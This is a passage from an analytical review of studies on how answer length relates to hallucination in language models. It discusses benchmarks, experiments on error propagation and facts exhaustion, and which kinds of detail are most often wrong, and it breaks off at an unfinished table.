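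HalluScore's prompt also told every model to leave out additional details, so the study measures only the elaboration that remained despite the instruction. A model with a low partial rate may just be good at following instructions, and it might add many false details if a user asked an open question. The range of average answer lengths is correspondingly narrow, from 5 to 25 words. In *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, median answer lengths ranged from 2 or 3 words for several commercial systems to 149 for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 1,000 for some open-weight models. The medians above 1,000 include long chains of intermediate reasoning, so word counts can measure different things for different models.

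Hallucination rates can differ more between prompts than between most models. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt specifying length and structure reduced the hallucination rate on LongFact questions from 83.6 to 12.3 percent in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8 to 14.8 percent in another. The rate for a base model, which had no instruction tuning and didn't follow the instructions, fell only from 92.9 to 90.4 percent. The paper suggests that the prompt changed which claims the models made. So a prompt meant to control length can also change the content, by different amounts for different models.

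A model that gives a long answer when asked to be brief may be uncertain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They used only questions with reference answers of up to three words and counted any longer response as verbose. The share of verbose responses ranged from 13.6 percent for Llama-3-70B to 74.2 percent for Mistral-7B. On all five question sets, the models were more uncertain when their responses were verbose. On one set of questions about research papers, verbose responses also contained a smaller share of the reference answer, by 27.6 percentage points.

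These comparisons are between answers by the same model, so they avoid some of the problems of comparing different models. But the verbose and concise answers were to different questions, and the questions that got verbose answers may have been harder. The scores also measure how much of the reference answer a response contains, not whether any added details are accurate. If uncertainty also lengthens answers in HalluScore, it could explain part of any correlation between length and partial hallucination.

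Labelling adds further uncertainty. Alansari and Luqman acknowledge that their labels may involve subjective judgement, particularly for partial hallucinations. Vague errors are one likely source of disagreement. Valjakka and colleagues, who used language models to judge answers, instructed them not to count a statement as a hallucination if it was wrong but vague. An annotator who followed this rule would accept "she was born in the nineties" even if it were wrong, while a stricter one would mark it as an error. A model that embellishes with vague details could therefore look more accurate than one that gives exact years.

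Disagreements over a few labels have a large effect because there are so few cases. GPT-5's published rate corresponds to about eight answers, so labeling four answers differently would change it by half. Longer answers also contain more details to check, so the partial hallucination rates for wordy models will be too low if annotators tire and overlook some details, or too high if they search long answers more suspiciously.

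### Other benchmarks that report length

Few studies report both length and hallucination for each model, and none of those below separates false details from wrong core answers as HalluScore does. The most informative is *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which examines eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. Each combines one of four language models with either BM25, which searches by keyword, or E5, which searches by meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. Das and colleagues counted the claims in each answer and treated a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it.

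The table gives results for six of the systems on the GDPR questions.

| System | Claims per answer | Average share of claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

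The system with the longest answers had the lowest share of hallucinated claims and tied for the lowest response error rate. Das and colleagues conclude that response length alone can't explain the higher hallucination rates of the open-weight models. Across all eight systems, the correlation between claims per answer and response error rate is −0.09 for the GDPR and 0.16 for the civil code. Eight systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

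The two GPT-4 systems show an effect of length that is not visible in the overall comparison. Their shares of hallucinated claims on the GDPR questions are almost identical, at 2.9 and 3.0 percent, but one made nearly twice as many claims per answer (13.5 versus 6.9). If errors were independent, 19 percent of answers with 6.9 claims would contain at least one error, as would 33 percent of those with 13.5. The measured rates are 20.1 and 30.9 percent, so the extra claims alone can account for the difference.

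GPT-5 was less consistent. On the GDPR questions, its response error rate was lower with BM25 than with E5, even though it made almost twice as many claims with BM25. The search method changed the evidence as well as the length of the answers, and BM25 may have found passages that supported more of what GPT-5 wrote.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. The two rounds together allow eight comparisons of GPT-5 and GPT-4 using the same search method and body of law. GPT-5 made more claims per answer in all eight, but had the higher response error rate in only six. The model with the larger share of hallucinated claims had the higher response error rate every time. Accuracy per claim therefore predicted which model would give more flawed answers better than length did.

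Many of these errors may be partial hallucinations. In the first round, about 61 percent of the answers with any hallucinated claim had exactly one, usually among several supported claims, though that one could have been the core answer. Das and colleagues also report stricter rates intended to count only contradicted claims, but these can't reliably separate false details from unsupported ones because some are higher than the broader rates that should include them. For GPT-4 with BM25 on the civil code, for example, the reported share of answers with a contradicted claim is 20.8 percent, while the share with a contradicted or unsupported claim is only 15.5 percent.

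Combining answers from different models can also hide a relationship that exists within each model. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and used response length to predict which responses contained a hallucination. Length had an AUROC of 0.782 across all the models, but between 0.88 and 0.91 for three of them individually. In the combined data, the shortest fifth of responses had a hallucination rate of 59.1 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for the next fifth. The paper attributes this to BiomedCLIP, which gave short outputs with many errors. In HalluScore, o3 similarly gave the shortest answers and had one of the highest rates of factual hallucination.

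The same study found that length was not a useful predictor on narrowly targeted questions, where its AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. According to the paper, this was because those answers were all short and varied too little in length. HalluScore's prompt similarly narrows the range of lengths, so a weak correlation there is poor evidence that length has no effect in ordinary use.

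The software company Vectara lists average summary length beside the hallucination rate on its public leaderboard. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles using only the information in the text. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The leaderboard is useful for comparing overall rates, which ranged from 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to more than 10 percent for several reasoning models when Vectara introduced the current version. But a summary has no short core answer, so the score can't identify partial hallucinations. The prompt also limits each summary to 20 percent of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. Vectara found more hallucination on longer articles, but these are also harder to summarise.

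## The same model asked for longer answers

The effect of length is hard to isolate by comparing different models, because a wordier model may also know more or follow instructions differently. A cleaner test is to ask one model the same question several times and change only the requested length. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2025 and then investigated why the longer answers were less accurate.

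### Precision from 100 to 500 words

The team prompted GPT-4o to write a biography or description of around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The subjects were 183 people of varying fame and 140 other entities, including the Hendra virus, the Palace of Versailles and the Fields Medal. GPT-4o always output the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The team then used BAFE, its two-stage checker, to judge every claim.

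For the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

These averages cover the whole answer, so they understate how unreliable the extra material is. Suppose that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words. If an answer of $L_1$ words has precision $P_1$ and a longer one of $L_2$ words has precision $P_2$, the precision of the added words is

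$$P_{\text{added}} = \frac{L_2P_2 - L_1P_1}{L_2 - L_1}$$

For the second hundred words of a biography, the formula gives $(200 \times 92.2 - 100 \times 94.5)/100 = 89.9$ percent. The table lists the results for the other lengths.

| Part of the answer | Precision | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, first 100 words | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Biographies, words 101 to 200 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Biographies, words 201 to 500 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
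| Other subjects, first 100 words | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Other subjects, words 101 to 500 | 96.6% | 3.4% |

In the biographies, the error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words and then hardly changes. Average precision continues to fall because the more accurate opening makes up a shrinking share of the text. If all further words had a precision of 89.4 percent, the average would approach that figure but never drop below it. The added claims would be slightly less accurate than this if longer answers contained fewer claims per hundred words. For example, if 200-word answers contained 1.7 times as many claims as 100-word answers, instead of twice as many, the added claims would have a precision of 88.9 percent.

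The model writes a new text for each requested length, whereas the calculation treats a long answer as a short one with more text at the end. In a 100-word biography of the judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the model gave the right year for his appointment as chief justice, but it gave a wrong year when asked for 200 words. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found that a length instruction can also change which claims a model makes.

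As answers get longer, the number of errors grows much faster than the error rate. A 500-word biography has about five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and each claim is 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported, so the longer biography contains about 8.6 times as many errors. Most of that increase would occur even if the error rate stayed the same.

The four-point fall in precision is small compared with the checker's mistakes. BAFE disagreed with human annotators on about 11 percent of claims, and Zhao and colleagues did not report its accuracy separately for short and long answers. If BAFE wrongly rejected 2 percent of true claims in short biographies and 6 percent in long ones, that difference alone would produce nearly all of the fall. This is possible because longer answers probably include more obscure facts that a single search may not find.

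Biographies have no core answer, so these figures measure factual precision rather than partial hallucination. The closest equivalent is the opening sentence, which usually identifies the person. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o choose the length of its biographies, precision was 97.08 percent in the first sentence, 92.01 percent in the second and 90.79 percent in everything after the first. An accurate identification followed by less accurate details resembles partial hallucination in a shorter answer.

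### Error propagation

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in accuracy. The first is error propagation, in which an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The second is long context, in which accuracy falls because the model has to take account of more preceding text. The third is facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details as it writes more on one topic.

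One test of error propagation measured whether errors come in runs. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim $x_t$ as 0 if the evidence supported it and 1 if not. In an answer with $N$ claims, let $d_t = x_t - \bar{x}$ be the difference between a claim's mark and the answer's average mark. The autocorrelation between claims $k$ places apart is

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

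A value near 0 means that an error gives no information about the claim $k$ places later. The average for neighbouring claims was around 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. Zhao and colleagues conclude that propagation is weak and short-lived.

But an autocorrelation of 0.1 matters when errors are rare. If 10 percent of claims are wrong, the chance of an error is 19 percent after a wrong claim, roughly double the 9 percent after a correct one. Some of this correlation may come from the checking process, because splitting one faulty sentence can produce several overlapping claims that all fail.

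In the other test, Zhao and colleagues had a model falsify the first sentence of each biography, then had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the false version. In their example, Harrison Ford's birth date changed from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
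| Everything after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The false opening lowered precision in the second sentence by only half a point, and precision over the whole continuation was slightly higher than before. The continuations also contained fewer claims (58.6 instead of 60.4), so GPT-4o may have left out some details that it would otherwise have got wrong. In one biography, the false opening put the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence still placed his show in Cleveland, and the text omitted a birth date that was wrong in the original.

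The change to the opening was mild, however, and the falsified sentences still had a precision of 83 percent because most of their details remained true. A wrong birth date also has little bearing on which films an actor made. The experiment shows that one false detail usually doesn't make the rest of a biography less accurate, but a more basic mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, could have a larger effect.

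### Long context

To test the effect of preceding text, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and checked only the second. That section was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first covered either early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words.

Precision in the career section barely changed when the section before it was longer. It fell from 92.50 to 92.26 percent as the section on early life grew from 100 to about 400 words. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose from 92.49 percent after about 150 words to 92.79 percent after 450.

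This is good evidence against the long-context explanation at these lengths, because the topic and length of the checked section stayed the same. It is also evidence against error propagation between topics, because a longer first section would normally contain more mistakes, yet the career section was no less accurate. But the context was still short, so the result may not apply to reports of many thousands of words.

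### Facts exhaustion

If facts exhaustion causes the decline, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 400 words divided between two. Zhao and colleagues tested this with pairs of topics, such as early life and career. In one condition, the model wrote a 400-word answer on each topic. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers with 200 words on each topic, one starting with early life and the other with career. Both conditions therefore had 400 words per topic.

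Dividing the words between two topics raised precision from 86.02 to 88.27 percent for early life and career, and from 82.49 to 85.35 percent for early life and personal life. Every answer was about 400 words long, so total length can't explain the difference. The earlier formula gives a precision of about 83.8 percent for the second 200 words on a topic in the first pair, and 79.6 percent in the second.

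The result is consistent with facts exhaustion but doesn't prove it. The two divided answers cover the same topics, so they probably repeat many of the same facts. In effect, the comparison is between the first 200 words on a topic, counted twice, and a full 400 words. It shows that accuracy falls as the model writes more on each topic, but it doesn't show whether the model was less certain of the later material.

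Padding could produce the same result. A model may have learned only a few facts about the early life of a little-known person but be asked for 400 words. In a section on the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o filled space with the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California. BAFE may count this kind of filler as an error. The model has then run out of facts, but the extra errors come from filling space, not from recalling uncertain knowledge.

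The checker might also reject more true claims in longer answers, because details that appear only in a long account of someone's childhood are less likely to be on Wikipedia or in the top search results. Another possibility is that the model makes mistakes in a long answer about facts it knows. In the Kakru biography, it got a date wrong that it could recall in a shorter answer.

The difference between free and assigned topics gives some indirect support for facts exhaustion. GPT-4o's 500-word biographies had a precision of 90.5 percent when it could choose what to include. Precision was lower for both of the pairs above when it had to cover two assigned topics in 400 words. A model that can choose its material may be able to avoid subjects it knows little about.

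A more direct test would ask the model separately about each detail that appears only in its long answers. If facts exhaustion explains the errors, the model should often get these details wrong when asked separately too. Zhao and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's internal knowledge, and they left closer study of facts exhaustion to future work.

### The same facts asked singly and together

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models give the same facts correctly in short and long answers. With help from an OpenAI model, they wrote five short questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure, then combined each set of five into one long request. In the request about the Punic Wars, for example, they asked for the dates of the first war, the total length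 of the wars, the two powers involved, the best-known Carthaginian general and the animals he took to Italy.

The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were more accurate on the separate questions than in the long answers. Both formats asked for the same facts, so the long answers can't have been worse merely because they moved on to more obscure details. If a model gets a fact right when asked about it separately but wrong in a longer answer, the error isn't due to the model running out of knowledge.

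Each model was either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73 to 78 percent of facts. On the rest, it was right in one format and wrong in the other, usually right when asked about the fact alone. Some of this inconsistency came from the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which disagreed with a human annotator on 8.0 percent of short answers and 5.2 percent of facts in long answers. If the grader's mistakes in the two formats were unrelated, they would make about 12 percent of facts look inconsistent even if none were. Correcting for them would reduce an observed inconsistency of 25 percent to about 17 percent.

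Accuracy also depended on where a fact came in the request. In the long answers, the models gave the first requested fact correctly 51.3 percent of the time and the fifth only 30.1 percent, a loss of about five percentage points per position. This drop is much steeper than the one in Zhao's experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count a missing fact as wrong, so some of the loss comes from omissions rather than false statements.

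The later questions may also have been harder. An OpenAI model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may have started with the best-known facts. The paper doesn't report accuracy by position for the questions asked separately, which would show whether the fifth question was harder even on its own. Randomizing the order of the requested facts would be a better test.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect facts tended to come in runs. After four correct facts, the next was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. After three wrong facts, the next was correct 24 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 45 percent. They interpret these results as errors and successes reinforcing themselves.

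Differences between topics could produce almost the same pattern without any reinforcement. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of getting each fact right on half the topics and a 20 percent chance on the other half, and that getting one fact right or wrong doesn't affect the next. After four correct facts in a row, the topic is very likely an easier one, so the next fact is correct 59.5 percent of the time. After three wrong facts in a row, the next is correct 24.4 percent of the time. Since half the topics in the study were popular and half obscure, the runs are weak evidence that one mistake causes another.

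The researchers also looked for differences inside four small Qwen models. Using 240 facts, they switched off components one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the two answers shared 31.6 percent of the components they used, compared with 27.2 percent when it got the fact right in only one. A model may therefore process the same fact somewhat differently in a long answer, but the difference in overlap is small and does not show what causes the mistakes.

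### Why studies disagree about propagation

Amit and colleagues found a much stronger effect of earlier errors than Zhao and colleagues did. In the DNA task, they edited a model's earlier output. Lowering its share of correct letters by 10 percentage points reduced the chance of a correct next letter by about 4 points on average. Adding errors lowered that chance at least twice as much as correcting errors raised it.

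The studies disagree partly because they falsified different amounts of the preceding text. Amit and colleagues could corrupt much of it, but Zhao and colleagues usually falsified one detail in a biography of about 60 claims. By the end of the biography, that detail made up one or two percent of the preceding claims. At the rate found in the DNA task, one false detail would reduce accuracy by less than a percentage point, which would be hard to detect.

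This doesn't explain the result for the second sentence. When GPT-4o wrote that sentence, the biography consisted only of the falsified opening, whose precision was 14 points lower than the original opening's. Based on the DNA result, the second sentence's precision should have fallen by about 6 points, but it fell by 0.5.

The task probably accounts for much of the rest. Every letter in the DNA task follows the same rule, so an output full of mistakes gives the model many bad examples to imitate. Claims in a biography are less closely connected, so a wrong birth date does little to make the model name the wrong film. Even among Amit's tasks, the link between earlier and later errors was weaker when models predicted the output of computer code and stronger in one of the matrix tasks. Those comparisons used unedited outputs, so they show an association but not necessarily a cause.

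Propagation should matter more when a later statement depends on an earlier one. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before answering factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of reasoning texts without a hallucinated fact led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of those with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

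Hard questions can cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers, so the paper also compared different attempts at the same question. A line fitted to the two success rates had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the lines pass close to zero, a hallucinated fact was associated with about 15 percent fewer correct answers, compared with 36 and 55 percent fewer before the adjustment. Even this smaller gap does not prove causation, because the researchers did not insert the false facts.

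### Later studies of long factual answers

The closest follow-up in 2026 supports the finding that accuracy falls as an answer continues. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, using a version of Claude with web search to extract and check the claims in their answers. Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changed from the start to the end of an answer, allowing each answer its own baseline error rate.

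On biographies and a set of open questions called LongFact++, the error rate rose significantly with position in the answer for 20 of 22 combinations of model and question set. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++. The error rates at the end of the answer were calculated from the published starting rates and relative increases.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Increase in points | Relative increase |
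|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% |

The larger Qwen3 models had lower error rates at both the start and the end, but Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their error rates generally grow by a larger proportion. The increase in percentage points was greatest for the 4B model and did not rise steadily with size above that. The 32B model had the largest relative increase mainly because it started with so few errors.

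The same issue affects Chakrabarti's evidence on propagation. In answers with both supported and unsupported claims, an error was 1.08 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one for the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely for the 8B model. The difference was 6 percentage points for the smallest model but 20 or 21 for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. The ratio rose from 1.7B to 8B because errors after a supported claim became rarer.

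These figures are also closer to Zhao's than they seem. For a series of right and wrong claims with a steady error rate, the difference between the two chances equals the autocorrelation between neighbouring claims. A difference of 21 points is therefore an autocorrelation of about 0.21, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies found a short-range link between errors, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weak and Chakrabarti treats as a central cause of hallucination.

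To test whether one false claim causes later ones, Chakrabarti adjusted each model's next-token probabilities as it wrote, using a larger model from the same family as a reference. The adjustment lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models showed unusual disagreement. Starting it after the first false claim reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent. This shows that the later errors were avoidable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the first false claim, because the adjustment brings in information from a stronger model. A more direct test would be to remove that claim and let the original model continue.

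Chakrabarti's results also suggest the decline is not limited to obscure subjects. In a smaller set of 48 subjects taken from real conversations, errors increased significantly with position in 10 of 11 models for subjects with a Wikipedia page and in 6 of 11 for those without. This doesn't rule out facts exhaustion, since a model can also run out of reliable details about a well-known subject. For obscure subjects, a model may make so many errors at the start that the rate has less room to rise.

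By contrast, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in hallucination towards the end of answers. It grouped answers by length into those with up to 6 claims, 7 to 12, and more than 12, and relatively few were in the longest group. If a 100-word biography contains about a dozen claims, most of these answers may have ended before the point at which precision fell in Zhao's experiment.

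Studies before Zhao's also disagreed. Zhao et al. report that Min et al. and Tu et al. found more errors in later text, while Zhou et al. found that longer descriptions did not lead to more hallucination. Zhou's study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), examined objects that models wrongly reported seeing in images. An image description can grow by covering more of what is visible, so the result doesn't directly contradict a decline in accuracy in biographies written from memory. The study also treats a late position in the text as one of three factors in hallucination, so total length and position can appear to have different effects even within one study.

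More recent work with images suggests that accuracy can rise with length before it falls. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) divided each model's responses into five groups by length. When the models received all the evidence in one message, accuracy rose from 55.8 percent in the shortest group to 58.9 percent in the middle one, then fell to 40.8 percent in the longest. The paper attributes the early rise to useful reasoning. When the evidence arrived over several messages, accuracy fell from 49.3 percent in the shortest group to 41.0 percent in the longest. Because the models chose their own lengths, they may have written longer responses to harder questions, which could explain much of the fall in both cases.

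*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied the requested length, but with only 50 questions. One model answered each question from the same retrieved passages in a single short sentence, at a normal length, or in detail. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated the one-sentence answers more faithful to the passages than the detailed ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers scoring 0.824, normal ones 0.791 and short ones 0.714.

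The reversal is not good evidence that detailed answers are more reliable. The instructions affected faithfulness partly by changing the length, so adjusting for length removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The adjusted scores also compare the three kinds of answer at equal lengths, even though the instructions were designed to make them differ in length. The unadjusted scores are more useful for someone deciding whether to ask for more detail.

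None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 across Zhao's full range of lengths. A study that did so with and without web search could also help separate the explanations. If facts exhaustion explains the decline, search should reduce it substantially, because the model could look up details it didn't remember reliably. If most of the decline comes from earlier mistakes misleading the model, search should help less, unless the model also uses it to check what it has already written.

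## Numbers and names among the added details

Zhao and colleagues point out one false detail in the 200-word Kakru biography, the year 2009. In the part of that biography they print, it is the only name or figure that does not appear in the 100-word version. Most of the other added words are praise or safe generalities, such as that Kakru completed a law degree and earned the respect of his peers.

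In HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman similarly write that wrong numbers and names are the most common partial hallucinations. They base this on sample answers and give no counts. Even with counts, it would be unclear whether models get names and numbers wrong more often than other details or just add more of them.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose models add 100 claims to their answers, 70 of which give a name or a number, and claims of every type are wrong 5 percent of the time. We would expect 3.5 errors among the names and numbers and 1.5 among the other claims. Names and numbers would therefore account for 70 percent of the expected errors, even though they are no more likely to be wrong than the other claims.

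Let $s$ be the share of added claims that give a name or number, and $q$ the share of errors that fall on those claims. If $e_1$ is the error rate for names and numbers and $e_2$ the rate for all other claims, then

$$\frac{e_1}{e_2} = \frac{q/s}{(1-q)/(1-s)}$$

The table shows how the same share of errors, 70 percent, can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Names and numbers as a share of added claims | Their error rate compared with other claims |
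|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5 times as high |
| 70% | The same |
| 85% | 0.4 times as high |

Names and dates are common in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) sorted the entities in Llama-3.1-8B's answers by type and found that dates, people and organisations were the most frequent. But that count leaves out claims without an entity, so we can't calculate $s$ from it.

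### Counts of error types

In *AraHalluEval*, which preceded HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman (2025) had people label errors in 12 models' answers to 300 Arabic questions and in their summaries of 100 articles. One answer could receive several labels. The table gives the average share of outputs with each main label, calculated from each model's published rates.

| Label | Answers to questions | Summaries |
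|---|---|---|
| Wrong value (date, age or other number) | 20.5% | 9.9% |
| Wrong name | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Factual contradiction | 30.9% | not used |
| Generic or imprecise | 22.6% | not used |
| Fabrication | not used | 19.7% |
| Faulty inference | not used | 12.3% |
| Inconsistent with the source | not used | 38.9% |

The paper describes value and name errors as dominant in answers to questions, but also reports that factual contradictions are the most frequent. These descriptions could both be right if annotators often gave the same mistake two labels. For 11 of the 12 models, the combined rate of wrong names and wrong values is within six percentage points of the rate of contradictions, and for the Arabic model Jais the two figures are equal, at 24.0 percent. The boundaries between the labels are also unclear, since the paper's example of a factual contradiction, an answer that names Robert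 Peel as Britain's first prime minister, is also a wrong name.

Many of these errors are probably in core answers, because the prompt asked for concise responses to questions such as when Yahoo was founded. The summaries have no short core answer, and wrong names and values were less common in them than fabrication. Alansari and Luqman suggest that wordier summaries risk more errors in numbers and names, so to compare models fairly, they calculate the share of wrong facts in each summary. They don't break this share down by type of fact.

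The error breakdown for HalluTruthQA-4K has a similar limitation. Bekhouche and colleagues define 22 narrow error types, including separate ones for wrong entities, dates and numbers, but publish shares only for five broad groups. Factual contradictions account for 58.9 percent of the marked errors, but that group includes wrong causes and definitions as well as wrong names, dates, numbers and places.

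Wrong numbers can also fall into other error groups. The false verse number in the answer about Surat al-Hajj counts as a numeric error, but a link to the wrong verse can also count as a citation mismatch, which belongs to the context inconsistency group. That group makes up 27.4 percent of all errors and 60.9 percent of those about Islamic knowledge.

Although the rule was to mark as little text as possible, only 8.1 percent of the marked spans are a single word. A lone wrong year or figure would usually take one or two words, so this roughly suggests that such errors are probably a minority in this collection. Span length is of little use for identifying wrong full names and dates, which can take several words.

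Other classifications divide errors by how they arise. *HAD* (2025) has one category for failures to recall a fact and another for faulty inferences, such as confusing two time periods. A wrong date could belong to either, so *HAD*'s counts wouldn't be comparable with those for HalluTruthQA-4K.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues list 20 error patterns in scholarly answers, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms. They also found wrong figures, such as the misreported range of percentages. One invented citation could count as one error or several, depending on whether annotators treat the author, title, year and page numbers separately. The list helps identify errors, but calculating an error rate would also require counting the correct figures and citations.

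*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucination rates by the topic of the user's question. The two highest rates, both 60 percent, were for mathematics and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars. The paper links these results to weaknesses in calculation and in reasoning about time, which are different from misremembering a date while adding a detail.

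### Error rates for different types of word

The most useful error rates come from Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had labelled claim by claim, used GPT-4o to transfer the labels to the words responsible, and checked and corrected the result by hand. Because they labelled correct words as well as wrong ones, they could calculate an error rate for each type of word. The last column below multiplies that rate by how common the type is.

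| Type of word | Share of all words | Error rate | Wrong words per 1,000 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 16 |
| Ordinary nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 59 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 57 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21 |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% | 18 |

Numbers have the highest error rate but account for the fewest wrong words in the table, because they are rare. Proper nouns account for more than three times as many, even though they are wrong slightly less often than ordinary nouns. Error counts alone would make names look far more error-prone than numbers.

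The differences in error rate are small. The gap between numbers and ordinary nouns is 2.6 percentage points. Because the biographies contain only roughly 1,350 number words, the margin of error on that gap would be about 2.9 points if errors were independent. The real margin is wider because errors cluster in biographies of the same person.

Yeh and colleagues also report that the rate often exceeds 30 percent for named entities, which here include dates and quantities, compared with 18.2 percent for all other words. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the other words include many like "he" and "on", which the labelling method treats as correct. Ordinary nouns are a fairer comparison.

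Names of people had an error rate of only 13.4 percent. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt already supplied the name of each biography's subject. Names that the model adds itself, such as those of colleagues or relatives, may therefore be wrong more often.

The error rate also rose over the course of a sentence, from 9 percent in the first six words to 25 percent in the middle and 36 percent in the last six. Dates and places often come at the end of an English sentence, as in "he was elevated in 2009", so the high rate for numbers could be partly due to their position. Sentence endings could equally have more errors because they contain more exact details.

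Some of the labels may also be wrong. Yeh and colleagues give a worked example that describes a man as born on March 9, 1941 in Ramos Mejia, and they mark the date as correct and the town as false. The Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has the same birth date, and Zhao and colleagues reproduce a text about him that gives his birthplace as Ramos Mejía.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, also found the highest rates for numbers and dates. For each type of entity, they calculated the share that appeared in false claims. In "Kakru became chief justice of Andhra Pradesh in 2009", for example, only the year is wrong, but the person and the place also count as hallucinated. This method may especially inflate the rate for dates, because a date usually accompanies an event and counts as wrong if the event is wrong.

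This evidence is only partly independent, because Qiu and colleagues also used the labels from Min and colleagues. The models that wrote those biographies date from 2023 or earlier, and biographies have no core answer. The two studies make it plausible that numbers are somewhat more error-prone than other details, but they don't show this for partial hallucinations by current models.

### Why exact details may be fragile

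A model often can't predict names and numbers from general patterns. A model that had never read about Kakru could safely write that he completed a law degree, because nearly every judge has one, but it could only guess the year he became chief justice. Many such facts probably also appear only a few times in a model's training text, so the model has little chance to learn them.

While building HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman observed more hallucinations on questions that involved numerical facts, people or places with similar names, or exact recall. This fits the explanation, but they had told their question writers to focus on names, numbers and rare knowledge, among other things. They also observed errors in answers to whole questions, not in added details.

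An exact value is also harder to get right than an approximate one. Suppose a model has learned that an event happened sometime from 1939 to 1943, with each year equally likely. It has a 20 percent chance of being right if it writes "in 1942" and an 80 percent chance if it writes "in the 1940s".

Finally, an exact value usually has many plausible substitutes. For HaluCheck, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, Qiu and colleagues had language models plant false details in real passages. The table shows one of these passages, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", rearranged as an answer to the question of whose orchestra released the record. The answer grows from the bare fact to a paragraph.

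| Added text | New name or figure | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
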